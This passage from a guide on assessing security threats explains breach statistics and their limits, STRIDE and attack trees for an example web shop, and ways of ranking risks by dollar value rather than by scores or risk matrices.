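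The ranking also depends on which stage of the attack Verizon counts. Attackers used stolen credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other method in the comparison. An intruder may enter through a vulnerability and then use an administrator's password to reach valuable files. Stronger login checks could stop that intruder at the second stage, so credentials are still worth protecting even though they are no longer the most common way in.

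These percentages are shares of breaches, not a firm's chance of having one. In an appendix to the Verizon report, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns that the finding that 48% of breaches involved ransomware does not mean a typical organisation has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack. Calculating that chance also requires the overall rate of breaches, which Verizon's data do not contain because nobody counts the firms that had no breach. If firms of a certain kind have a 4% chance of a breach each year, and 31% of their breaches begin with an exploited vulnerability, their chance of a breach that begins this way is about 1.2% a year. If the overall rate were 10%, it would be 3.1%.

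A threat's share of breaches can rise while the danger it poses falls. If a group of firms had 100 breaches one year, 20 of them through vulnerabilities, and 60 the next year, 18 of them through vulnerabilities, the share would rise from 20% to 30% although there were fewer such breaches.

A breach reaches Verizon only if the attack succeeds, someone notices it, and the details get to one of the contributors, so many breaches are missing from the data. A spy who copies files quietly is less likely to appear than a gang that publishes its victims' names to pressure them. Verizon acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented for this kind of reason. It puts the margin of error for breaches at 0.9 percentage points at best, but that covers only random sampling error and does not account for whole categories of breach that are hard to see.

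Verizon's data sources also change from year to year. For this edition, Verizon added contributors and collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. A single campaign that exploits one popular program can produce hundreds of breaches, so some of the rise from 20% to 31% could be due to better collection.

Whether the new ranking will last depends partly on why it changed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), Verizon suggested that attackers may already be using AI to find and exploit more vulnerabilities. Help Net Security considers slow repairs a better explanation, because the data predate the boom in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Verizon's figures do show slower repairs. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and the typical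 time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had 16 vulnerabilities from the list to fix, up from 11. If AI is now adding to that number, as TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) expects, the share of breaches that begin with an exploited vulnerability could rise further. By December 2026 the newest breaches in the report were more than a year old, so a firm should check the ranking against recent warnings before relying on it.

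Despite these limits, the report is useful for working out how a breach would probably happen. Martin-Vegue suggests that an organisation start with the figures for its industry, size and region, then ask whether its defences are better or worse than those that failed. The best evidence is its own past incidents, the results of break-in attempts by hired testers, and its ability to detect intruders. In his example, attackers have fooled a hospital's staff with fake emails twice in eighteen months, and 28% of staff click on simulated ones. The hospital also has no second login check for remote access, so it has good reason to consider itself more vulnerable to such emails than its industry's average.

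### Data that include the cases where nothing happened

Insurance records can supply some of what breach reports lack, because an insurer knows how many policies it sold as well as how many customers claimed. If 10,000 similar firms held cyber insurance for a year and 150 of them claimed for a breach, the claim rate would be 1.5% a year. If 31% of those breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, the rate for that route would be about 0.5% a year. The estimate is rough, because the insurer's customers may differ from the firms in Verizon's records, but a firm can compare this probability with those of its other risks.

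Insurers can use claims data to compare customers who have a particular defence with those who don't, but the data have gaps. Firms that buy insurance may be more careful than others, or more worried, and insurers turn some applicants away. A customer also won't claim for a theft it never noticed or a loss too small to be covered. A claim rate therefore measures noticed, insured losses, and the rate of all incidents is probably higher.

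FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given software vulnerability somewhere in the next 30 days. Its model learns from vulnerabilities that attackers ignored as well as those they exploited. The scores can be checked against later attacks. If they are accurate, attackers will exploit about 20 of every 1,000 vulnerabilities scored at 2% within 30 days.

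An EPSS score estimates the chance that a vulnerability will be attacked anywhere, not at a particular firm. A firm that doesn't use the software isn't at risk even if the score is 90%, and a firm that runs it on a public website is at more risk than one that keeps it on an isolated machine. The score also leaves out how much damage an attack would do. Its main use is to help a firm with hundreds of vulnerabilities, and time to fix only some, decide which to fix first.

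An analysis in the Verizon report tracked about 1,000 vulnerabilities over six years. For each day, it recorded how long it had been since the last known attack and whether another came within 30 days. The chance of another attack fell by about half after 30 days without one, halved again at 90 days, and halved once more at around nine months. After about a year, it was roughly the same as for a vulnerability that nobody had ever exploited. A list of attacks alone could not have shown this, because it would have left out the days without one. Verizon warns that AI could change the pattern, which may exist partly because attackers can maintain only so many attack tools at once.

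### Threats with few or no precedents

Past incidents are a better guide to common threats than to the most serious ones, which may never have happened. Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than anything in the past, and that reference classes are harder to find for new technologies. An average can also be of limited use to someone who faces a risk only once. As Park notes, an expected value describes the average result over many repetitions, and a firm that goes bankrupt in the first year can't try again.

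Fewer threats are unprecedented than people assume. Flyvbjerg observes that most projects are new to the organisation planning them but use technology that is familiar elsewhere. Similarly, a hospital that has never had a ransomware attack can learn from hundreds that have. The forecasting tournaments included questions about events that sceptics regard as unique, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone, and Chang and colleagues still found that using comparison classes was associated with better forecasts. For the Greek question, a forecaster could start with how often countries had left other currency unions and adjust from there.

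Where there are truly no cases, the rule of 3/*n* still gives an upper bound, but only if cases would occur independently of each other. Suppose 2,000 water utilities have operated for ten years without an attacker cutting off a town's water through the utility's computers. That is 20,000 utility-years, so the upper bound for each utility is about 3/20,000, or 0.015% a year. This would be reassuring if the attackers were separate criminals choosing targets one at a time.

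A record of no attacks would be much less reassuring if a foreign government had already broken into hundreds of the utilities and was waiting for a war, because one decision could set off all the attacks together. The Volt Typhoon intrusions make this scenario plausible. The evidence would then be only ten years in which that government chose not to act, and the upper bound on the yearly chance of an attack would be 3/10, or 30%. A better reference class would be past conflicts in which a government had the means to sabotage its enemy's utilities, and the estimate would be based on how often it did so. There would be few cases, and adversaries change their methods, so the estimate would have a wide range.

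A wide range is still useful if it is reported with the assumption behind it. In this example, the upper bound rises from 0.015% to 30% if the attacks would not be independent, so the utilities would learn more from finding out who is in their networks than from collecting another ten years of records.

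## Tracing how each source could cause harm

Sources and base rates show who might cause harm and how often, but not how they would do it. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* distinguishes broad threats, such as criminal groups, unhappy employees and human error, from technical ones, such as missing encryption. A broad threat can usually do damage only when several technical threats combine, so tracing how a source could cause harm means finding those combinations.

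The example here is a small web shop. Customers place orders through a web server, which stores accounts and orders in a database and sends card charges to an outside payment provider. The people running the shop worry about thieves, dishonest customers, their own staff and equipment failures.

### Drawing the system

The usual first step is to draw a data flow diagram, which shows where data is stored, where it moves and what handles it. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues describe the standard symbols in *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*. Rectangles stand for people and systems outside the analyst's control (here, the customer and the payment provider). A circle stands for a running program (the web server), two parallel lines for stored data (the database), and one-way arrows for data flows.

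Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts of the system the shop trusts and parts it doesn't. Trust depends on the purpose. The shop trusts the payment provider to charge cards, but has no reason to let it read customers' order histories.

| Data flow | From | To | Crosses a trust boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login, order and card details | Customer | Web server | Yes |
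| Web pages | Web server | Customer | Yes |
| Payment request | Web server | Payment provider | Yes |
| Payment confirmation | Payment provider | Web server | Yes |
| New orders and accounts | Web server | Database | No |
| Stored orders and accounts | Database | Web server | No |

Hernan and colleagues recommend a simple check for mistakes in a diagram, which is to make sure that every data store has someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it. In the shop, customers can look up their past orders, but staff must also read the orders to pack them. This diagram leaves out staff for simplicity, so it doesn't show threats that start with an employee's account. A real diagram should include them.

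The same paper advises treating everything on the far side of a trust boundary as an outsider, even if it runs the shop's own software. Suppose the shop's web page sends the price back to the server with each order. The customer controls the browser and can change $200 to $2 before sending the order, so the server should look up the price itself.

Flows inside a boundary are less exposed but still carry some risk. The analyst may have wrongly assumed that the server and database share a machine, or the shop may later move the database elsewhere. Hernan and colleagues would examine these flows but spend more time on those that cross the internet. Shostack also suggests starting with whatever crosses a trust boundary, because threats tend to cluster there.

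### STRIDE

Once the diagram is finished, the analyst can go through it using STRIDE, the list of six kinds of threat from Kohnfelder and Garg's 1999 memo. Each kind violates a property that a secure system should have.

| Category | Meaning | Property lost | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | A thief logs in with a customer's password |
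| Tampering | Changing data or programs without permission | Integrity | A customer changes the price in an order |
| Repudiation | Denying an action, truthfully or not | Non-repudiation | A customer denies having placed an order |
| Information disclosure | Showing data to someone who shouldn't see it | Confidentiality | A thief copies customers' addresses |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable or too slow to use | Availability | A flood of traffic stops people from ordering |
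| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one shouldn't have | Authorisation | A customer uses a software flaw to act as an administrator |

Not every category applies to every part of the diagram. The usual version of the chart, which Shostack (2014), in *Threat Trees*, reproduces with small additions, is as follows:

| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
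|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside person or system | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| Running program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data flow | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| Data store | | Yes | If it holds logs | Yes | Yes | |

Logs are a special case because they are the shop's evidence of who did what. A dishonest customer who deleted the record of an order could deny having placed it.

For the web shop, the chart gives 2 threats each for the customer and the payment provider, 6 for the server, 3 for the database and 3 for each of the six flows. That makes 31 combinations, or 32 if the database holds logs. Shostack also offers a quicker rule of about five threats per element, or 50 for the shop's ten elements. That estimate is too high for a diagram made up mostly of data flows, and a team that tried to reach 50 would probably be padding its list.

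Someone could tamper with the payment confirmation by forging it or changing the amount. A denial-of service attack could block confirmations, so that the shop never sent goods that customers had paid for. Information disclosure matters less here if the message contains only an order number and an amount.

People might miss some attacks if they work only from the category names, so Microsoft also developed lists of the ways each threat can happen. In an example from Hernan and colleagues, a company collects sales figures over the internet. The first question on the list for tampering with a data flow is whether the flow is protected against someone resending an old message. Without that protection, a salesperson could send the same genuine figures twice to win a trip to Hawaii. In the web shop, a customer with a genuine payment confirmation could send it again to get a second order free.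 To prevent this, the server could accept each confirmation only once and only for the order it names.

Shostack's list of ways to spoof a customer includes more than guessing the password. A thief might find the password in a leak from another website where the customer reused it, or go through a password reset with weaker checks than the login page. The shop could spend a lot on its login page and still leave these routes open.

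STRIDE is thorough, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the system, and *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018) reports that its users still miss a fair number of threats. STRIDE also doesn't identify who would carry out each attack, so the analyst should match each one to the list of sources. For example, a dishonest customer has a reason to resend a payment confirmation, while an extortionist is more likely to block the shop's traffic.

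The analyst can also use the diagram to study accidents, by asking what would stop working if each element failed. If the payment provider goes offline, the shop can still show its products and might save orders to charge later, but if the database fails, the shop can do neither.

### Attack trees

An attack tree has the adversary's goal at the top, or root, and the ways of achieving it underneath, each of which can be broken down further. The analyst draws an OR node where the adversary needs only one of several alternatives, and an AND node where every step is necessary.

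Shostack suggests starting with a few broad branches, such as attacking the software, gaining physical access and subverting a person. Here is a tree for a thief who wants to copy the shop's customer records, with invented costs:

- **Copy the customer records** (OR)
  - Break into the web server (AND)
    - Find a flaw that the shop has not fixed: $6,000
    - Write a program that uses the flaw to extract the records: $2,000
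  - Log in as the administrator (AND)
    - Get the password (OR)
      - Send the administrator a fake email: $500
      - Buy the password from someone who stole it: $1,500
    - Get past the second login check (OR)
      - Phone the administrator and talk them into approving the login: $2,500
      - Steal the administrator's phone: $4,000
  - Bribe an employee to copy the records: $20,000

The last two branches involve staff, whom the diagram left out. Someone who starts from the thief's goal is likely to think of them anyway.

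Under Schneier's rules for combining costs, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. Getting the password therefore costs $500 and getting past the second check costs $2,500, so logging in as the administrator costs $3,000. Breaking into the server costs $6,000 + $2,000 = $8,000. The cheapest way to copy the records is therefore to log in as the administrator.

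The answer depends on the adversary. In the table below, we assume the administrator would notice a strange login within days and the shop fixes flaws within a few months.

| Adversary | Goal | Money available | Cheapest suitable path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Sell the records once | $5,000 | Administrator's account, $3,000 |
| Skilled programmer | Sell the records once | $1,000 | Break into the server, at the cost of their own time |
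| Small-time spy | Copy new orders for a year | $5,000 | None |
| Well-funded spy | Copy new orders for a year | $50,000 | Bribe an employee, $20,000 |
| Extortionist | Take the shop offline on its busiest day | $1,000 | Rent a flood of traffic, $300 |

The programmer doesn't need the hired help that the other thief has to pay for. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* recommends estimating time instead of money for attackers like the programmer. The extortionist needs a separate tree, because taking the shop offline is a different goal from copying its records.

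Probabilities can change the picture again. Suppose that the fake email works half the time and the phone call 40% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that both work is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Suppose also that finding a flaw has an 80% chance of success and extracting the records has a 75% chance, which gives 60% for breaking into the server. If the thief could sell the records for $40,000, the average profit would be:

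- Administrator's account: 0.2 × $40,000 − $3,000 = $5,000
- Breaking into the server: 0.6 × $40,000 − $8,000 = $16,000

A thief with $5,000 can afford only the first, but one with $10,000 would do better to break into the server. A thief with $11,000 could try both. At an OR node, the chance that at least one attempt works is one minus the chance that they all fail, so here it is 1 − (0.8 × 0.4) = 68%.

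These calculations assume that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another, which is often false when people are involved. An administrator who falls for a fake email may also be more likely to trust a caller, so the true chance of both could be well above 20%. Accidents can be linked too. If the database's disk has a 2% chance of failing in a year and its backup has a 10% chance of being unusable, the chance of losing the data seems to be 0.2%, but it is higher if both machines are in the same basement, where one flood could destroy them both.

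The costs are also guesses unless somebody researches them, and Schneier warns that they change as attacks get easier. But even rough numbers can show where effort would be wasted. Schneier's tree for PGP, an email encryption program, shows that people who worried about the length of its encryption keys were mostly worrying about the wrong thing, because recording what someone types is much easier than breaking the encryption, whatever the key length.

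A tree also shows when a defence will achieve less than it seems to. In Schneier's tree for a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person more might raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest such attack would then cost only $60,000, because an attacker could threaten the person instead.

The main weakness of a tree is that nobody can tell when it is complete. In Shostack's example, an analyst who asks how to open a safe without the combination may not think of freezing it with liquid nitrogen and breaking it with a hammer. Shevchenko and colleagues add that the method assumes a good deal of security expertise. Showing the tree to someone else helps, as does asking at every node whether there is another way to do the same thing. Group drafting may work less well. A team that built large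 trees of threats to US elections tried to sort them in a group session and failed, so individuals did it instead.

### Checking the routes against real attacks

A tree contains only what the people who drew it thought of. They can look for what they missed by comparing it with ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, compiles the catalogue from public reports. The catalogue sorts techniques by the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting in, stealing passwords or avoiding detection. It also lists groups of attackers and the techniques each has used.

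In *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*, Schechter, Ballard and colleagues (2024) work through an example for MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, using a fictional ankle monitor that warns of strokes and sends its readings to a phone and an online service. They draw a data flow diagram, pick out the parts the device can't do without, and build an attack tree for stealing the wearer's location. They then match each step to a technique in ATT&CK where they can. For example, they match one way into a patient's online account to "Browser Session Hijacking".

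Next, they collect techniques from the catalogue without relying on the tree. For the part of the tree that deals with the online service, they look for techniques that attackers have used:

1. against Azure AD, the Microsoft login system that the service depends on;
2. in attacks by groups known to target the industry (a search for "medical" leads them to a group called FIN7);
3. through software that works against the system, such as a tool called ROADTools;
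4. in past campaigns against healthcare organisations.

Nine techniques appeared in both the tree and this evidence, and 17 appeared only in the tree. Three appeared only in the evidence, including "Multi-Factor Authentication Request Generation", in which an attacker who has someone's password sends them login requests, hoping they will approve one. The tree did include intercepting login codes.

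A technique like that could make the web shop's customer records cheaper to steal. If sending the administrator repeated requests cost $100, compared with $2,500 for a phone call, the cheapest path to the records would cost $600 instead of $3,000, and a thief with only $1,000 could afford it.

Schechter and colleagues keep the techniques that appear only in the tree, because an attack may be possible before anyone has used it. For instance, researchers had published working attacks on the kind of Bluetooth connection the monitor uses, but groups that attack healthcare had generally not targeted Bluetooth. Schechter and colleagues give stealing data over Bluetooth a medium priority.

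The monitor is fictional, so the exercise demonstrates the procedure but doesn't test whether it finds more threats than a tree alone. Like breach reports, ATT&CK contains only what somebody noticed and made public. A group that has attacked medical companies may also have no interest in where patients are. The exercise includes such groups' techniques anyway, because attackers often break into one company to reach its partners or customers. That is reasonable for a list of possible routes, but it is weak evidence that a particular group will attack this device.

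### Assumptions

All of these techniques depend on the analyst's assumptions. The tree for the shop's records has no branch for breaking the encryption between the customer and the server, because the analyst assumed that the encryption works. Such assumptions are necessary, since nobody has time to examine everything, but each one can hide threats.

*A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examines 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of the same system, an online service that produces and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Students made 91 of the models and experts made the other five. They worked on paper for two and a half hours and wrote down their assumptions on a separate sheet.

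Most assumptions (59%) were reasons for leaving out a threat. For example, assuming that encryption keys are stored safely rules out every threat that begins with a stolen key. Most of the others were reasons why a threat was present or deserved a certain priority. Among the experts' assumptions, 74% were reasons for leaving out a threat, but the experts wrote only 38 in total.

Only 30% of the assumptions came with an explanation of how they affected the threat model. A typical entry was "passwords are encrypted", with no mention of which threats this ruled out. If the passwords later turned out not to be encrypted, a reader would have to work out which threats to reconsider. Only about 9% of the assumptions referred to attackers, even indirectly, although whether a threat is plausible depends heavily on what attackers want and can do.

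Van Landuyt and Joosen judged 39 of the students' 602 assumptions implausible. One student assumed that delivery reports would be useless to an attacker, but the reports reveal who has received and read a document.

The percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the study covered a single system, most participants were students, and the time limit may have encouraged them to rule threats out. Van Landuyt and Joosen reply that companies are short of time too. Whatever the percentages, a single false assumption can hide a serious threat.

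Assumptions are easier to challenge if the record includes what each one excludes. Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend this, and they describe a template by Shostack that also has spaces for the impact if the assumption is wrong, whom to ask about it and who is following it up. The web shop's record might look like this:

| Assumption | Threats left out because of it | If it is wrong | How to test it | Who checks |
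|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payment provider confirms only real payments | False confirmations from the provider | The shop sends out unpaid goods | Compare confirmations with the bank statement every week | Bookkeeper |
| Only the web server can connect to the database | Direct attacks on the database from the internet | A thief can skip the web server | Try to connect from an outside computer every month | Administrator |
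| The administrator never approves a login they didn't start | Repeated login requests | A stolen password is enough to copy the records | Send test requests without warning | Owner |

Similarly, an analyst using a tree can mark a branch as impossible instead of deleting it, as Shostack suggests. Others can then see that someone considered the attack and test whether it really is impossible.

Publishing the assumptions lets outsiders challenge them as well. Van Landuyt and Joosen give the example of SecureDrop, a system that news organisations use to receive documents from anonymous sources. Its public documentation lists the assumptions its security depends on.

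An assumption can also become false after someone writes it down. Hernan and colleagues point out that threats often appear when people join systems together, because doing so breaks assumptions that were safe for each system alone. If the shop hires a delivery company and lets it read addresses straight from the database, the second assumption in the table becomes false when the connection goes live. Whoever approves the connection should check the table first.

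## Ranking the threats and choosing defences

Once an analyst has traced the routes to harm and estimated how often each kind of attack happens, the next step is to decide which defences are worth buying. Security analysts usually start from this formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) assesses the risks to an imaginary chemical plant. One threat is that someone drives a vehicle bomb through the main gate to a storage tank.

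| Term | Meaning in the formula | Unit | Vehicle bomb at the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | How often someone attempts the attack | Attempts per year | 0.000075, or once in about 13,000 years |
| Vulnerability | The chance that an attempt succeeds | None (a probability) | Almost 100% |
| Consequence | The loss if it succeeds | Dollars per successful attack | About $200 million |
| Risk | The average loss | Dollars per year | About $15,000 |

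"Threat" and "vulnerability" have narrower meanings here than usual, because both have to be numbers. Checking the units helps catch mistakes, such as entering one of Verizon's figures for the share of breaches in the first row.

To get a single figure for the loss, McGill and colleagues count each death as $6 million and each day of lost production as $100,000, then add repairs, lost goods and environmental damage. Deaths make up more than 90% of the $200 million, so the total depends heavily on the value placed on a life. An analyst who doesn't want to put a price on deaths can keep separate annual totals for deaths and dollars.

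The vulnerability term depends on the defences already in place. The plant's guards have to detect an attacker, reach them in time and defeat them, and the attack can succeed if any of these steps fails. If someone carries a bomb through the gate on foot, the guards have a 94% chance of intercepting them and a 90% chance of then defeating them. They therefore stop about 85% of such attacks, but they have almost no chance of stopping a vehicle.

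Accidents involve no attempts, so the analyst replaces the first two terms with the accident's yearly rate. The formula is less reliable when adversaries change their plans in response to a defence.

### Risk removed per dollar

Suppose a clinic is worried about ransomware, staff who send medical records to the wrong person, and espionage by a foreign state. All figures for the clinic are invented. The yearly chances already combine the first two terms of the formula, so the 8% for ransomware could mean an average of 0.4 serious attempts a year, each with a 20% chance of success.

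| Threat | Chance per year | Loss | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 8% | $2,000,000 | $160,000 |
| Misdirected records | 40% | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| State espionage | 0.2% | $10,000,000 | $20,000 |

The clinic is considering one defence against each threat. It could install software fixes faster (patching), buy a program that checks the recipient before a message goes out, or hire specialists to watch its network for spies.

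| Defence | Cost per year | Effect | Risk removed per year | Risk removed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | $40,000 | Cuts ransomware by 60% | $96,000 | $2.40 |
| Message checks | $10,000 | Halves misdirected records | $10,000 | $1.00 |
| Specialist monitoring | $100,000 | Halves espionage | $10,000 | $0.10 |

Patching saves the clinic $56,000 a year after costs. Message checks break even, and monitoring loses $90,000 a year.

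The clinic would have chosen worse defences if it had ranked the threats themselves. Espionage would come first in a ranking by size of loss, and misdirected records in a ranking by likelihood. Ranking by yearly risk correctly puts ransomware first but leaves the other two tied, although message checks remove ten times as much risk per dollar as monitoring. The size of a threat sets only the maximum that a defence could save. If the best defence against ransomware cost $100,000 a year and cut that risk by 5%, it would save $8,000 a year, and the clinic should spend the money elsewhere even though ransomware was its largest risk.

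McGill and colleagues use the same ratio for the chemical plant. A vehicle barrier costs $5,000 a year and removes about $16,000 of risk, or $3.19 per dollar spent. Adding better access control raises the cost to $6,000 and lowers the ratio to $2.68, which still looks good, but the extra $1,000 removes only $142 of risk. A buyer should therefore check what each addition achieves, because a package can have a good ratio even when one of its defences adds little.

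### How wrong the estimates can be

The clinic's estimate of the yearly chance of espionage is little better than a guess, so the clinic should check how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. Monitoring halves a $10 million loss, so it is worth $5 million multiplied by the yearly chance of espionage. Monitoring is worth its $100,000 cost only if that chance is above 2%, which is ten times the estimate. The clinic doesn't need to settle whether the true chance is 0.1% or 0.5%, because monitoring would cost more than it saves in either case.

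The clinic should also check what happens if two estimates are wrong at once. If espionage were three times as likely and four times as costly as estimated, monitoring would remove $120,000 of risk a year and be worth buying. A clinic that treats senior officials might consider this plausible.

Patching, by contrast, is comfortably worth its cost, since it breaks even at a ransomware risk of about 3.3% a year and the estimated risk is 8%. Message checks only break even at the 40% figure, so even a small change in it would decide whether they are worth buying. The clinic would therefore learn more from counting its misdirected messages for a few months, which is cheap, than from commissioning a study of foreign intelligence agencies.

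When several inputs are uncertain, an analyst can give each one a range and calculate how often the defence's benefits exceed its cost. McGill and colleagues did this for the vehicle barrier and found an 85% chance that it would be worth its cost. The reliability of that estimate depends on how accurate the ranges are.

### Defences that work against several threats

So far each defence has affected one threat, but many affect more. Suppose the program that checks outgoing messages also scans incoming ones for malicious attachments, and that this cuts ransomware risk by 15%, or $24,000. The program would then remove $34,000 of risk in total, including the original $10,000. That is $3.40 for each dollar spent, which would make it the best purchase on the list, ahead of patching.

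The savings overlap if the clinic buys both. Patching alone would reduce the ransomware risk from $160,000 to $64,000, and the scanner would then remove 15% of what was left, or $9,600. Together they would remove $115,600 a year, less than the $130,000 sum of their separate savings. This assumes the scanner works equally well against attacks that patching doesn't stop. If both mostly stop the same attacks, the total is lower still.

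A fixed budget can also make the ratio misleading. If a clinic with $45,000 to spend bought the scanner first, it would remove $34,000 of risk and have $35,000 left, too little for patching. Spending $40,000 on patching instead would remove $96,000. When defences are expensive and can't be bought in part, it is safer to list the combinations the budget allows and compare the total risk each would remove. Three defences give at most eight combinations, including buying nothing.

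### Scores and coloured grids

Many organisations avoid these calculations by scoring threats. DREAD, a scheme for computer security, asks for a rating from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility (how reliably the attack works), exploitability (how easy it is to carry out), affected users, and discoverability (how easy the weakness is to find). The sum is the threat's score. Here are two invented threats to the clinic's website:

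| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can change the colours of the home page | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 41 |
| A skilled attacker can copy every patient's records | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 34 |

The harmless prank ranks higher because DREAD adds the scores. The risk formula multiplies likelihood by loss, so a tiny loss keeps the risk small however easy the attack is. If pranksters changed the colours ten times a year and each repair cost $200, the risk would be $2,000 a year. If there were a 2% yearly chance of losing the records, at a cost of $3 million, the risk would be $60,000 a year. DREAD also has no rating for whether anyone wants to carry out the attack.

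Adding up scores can still work if someone checks the results. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out that simple linear scores can beat intuition when their makers have tested the predictions against what happened, but objects that many people who use scores in risk analysis never do this. A clinic could test its scores by checking after a year or two whether the threats with high totals had caused more harm than the rest.

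The other common shortcut is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other, and a colour or priority in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that people use them to assess terrorism, road-building and climate risks, and that national and international standards have encouraged their use. But Cox found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions.

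This is how the clinic's three threats might look on a typical grid:

| | Loss under $100,000 | Loss of $100,000 to $5 million | Loss over $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% a year | Medium: misdirected records | High | High |
| 1% to 10% a year | Low | Medium: ransomware | High |
| Under 1% a year | Low | Low | Medium: state espionage |

All three are rated "medium", although the risk from ransomware is eight times as large as either of the others. Cox, who calls this range compression, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, possibly less than 10%.

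A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. On the clinic's grid, a threat with a 9% chance of causing a $4.9 million loss would be rated medium, and one with an 11% chance of causing a $110,000 loss would be rated high. The expected loss is $441,000 a year from the first and about $12,000 from the second.

Eight to Late (2009), in an account of Cox's proof, explains that the ranking can even be worse than a random one when the likelier threats are the less severe ones. A simpler two-by-two grid might be divided at a 50% chance and a $500,000 loss. A threat is "low" if it falls below both lines and "medium" if it is above only one.

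| Threat | Chance per year | Loss | Rating | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | $100,000 | Medium | $65,000 |
| B | 35% | $400,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| C | 10% | $650,000 | Medium | $65,000 |

The grid ranks B last, although B is more than twice as large a risk as either of the others. It always gets the order of A and B wrong, so it does worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. The clinic's own threats follow the same pattern, with the most likely causing the smallest loss and the least likely causing the largest.

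Cox also objects that the ratings are subjective. A misdirected record might usually cost a few thousand dollars and occasionally half a million. One person could rate the typical case and another the worst case, so they would put the same threat in different columns. The colour of a cell also doesn't indicate what a defence would cost or how well it would work, so the clinic could not use even a perfect matrix to decide what to buy.

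Defenders of risk matrices mostly argue that they are practical. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) is critical of matrices but lists the reasons for their popularity: they are simple, the traffic-light colours are easy to understand, organisations have used them for decades, and people value them most when they have little data. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, people in the oil industry told Bratvold, a critic of matrices, that they were good communication tools despite their flaws. Bratvold replied that risk management is too important for simplicity to be the goal, and that matrices lead people into the wrong conversation.

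There is some evidence that a risk matrix communicates better when its cells grow as the risk increases, a design the British government used in its 2020 National Risk Register. The Winton Centre, a University of Cambridge group that studied how to present risks, asked members of the public which of two risks was worse. Its paper *The Risk Matrix* reports that people using the redesigned matrix answered 11 of 18 questions correctly. Guessing would get about 9 right, so the result is modest support even for the improved version.

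A clinic that lacks data can still estimate risk in dollars. To put ransomware in the middle row of the matrix, it has to decide that the yearly chance of an attack is between 1% and 10%. Multiplying that range by the $2 million loss gives a risk of $20,000 to $200,000 a year. This estimate takes no more evidence than choosing the colour did, and the clinic can compare it with the price of patching. A matrix can then be a reasonable way to show the results to a board, especially with the dollar figures printed in the cells.

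### The design basis threat

The clinic's method works badly for a nuclear power plant. Terrorist attacks on plants are so rare that nobody can estimate their yearly rate with much confidence, and most of the loss would fall on the public rather than the company that pays for the guards. Governments therefore often give the operator a design basis threat, which describes the adversary that the site must withstand. The operator then has to estimate whether its defences would stop that adversary, but not how likely an attack is.

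The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains how to write one in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021). The government first assesses threats across the country, using intelligence, police records and past incidents, including attacks on other kinds of target. It then derives the design basis threat in five steps:

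1. Pick out the adversaries who could cause an unacceptable release of radiation and might want to.
2. Group them into types, such as terrorists or criminals, and describe each type's numbers, weapons, skills and other characteristics.
3. Adjust the descriptions for policy reasons, such as cost or a wish to be cautious.
4. Adapt them to the particular site or activity.
5. Consult those affected and settle the final version.

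For the first step, the IAEA warns against leaving out an adversary just because the site's current defences would defeat it. If the adversary isn't in the document, the operator could later remove those defences without breaking any rule. The IAEA also advises caution about dismissing a highly capable group that seems to have no motive, since the evidence about motives may be poor. In the second step, the analyst has to describe an adversary that could really exist, and so shouldn't simply combine the largest group, the heaviest weapons and the best inside help found anywhere.

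The result can be as short as a table. The IAEA's model has spaces for the number of attackers, their weapons and explosives, whether they are willing to die, and whether an insider helps them passively or actively. The operator turns these into attack scenarios and designs its defences to stop them. The IAEA suggests reviewing the document every 12 to 18 months, or sooner if an event changes the threat.

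Some credible threats are too much for any private guard force. The IAEA gives the state the main responsibility for these, although the operator may still have to help limit the damage. The United States treats air attacks this way. C&EN's *Nuclear sites need not plan for air attack* reports that in 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected a citizens' group's request that plants defend against deliberate attacks by aircraft. The commission left that job to the military and other federal bodies, but plants still had to be able to limit the effects of large fires and explosions.

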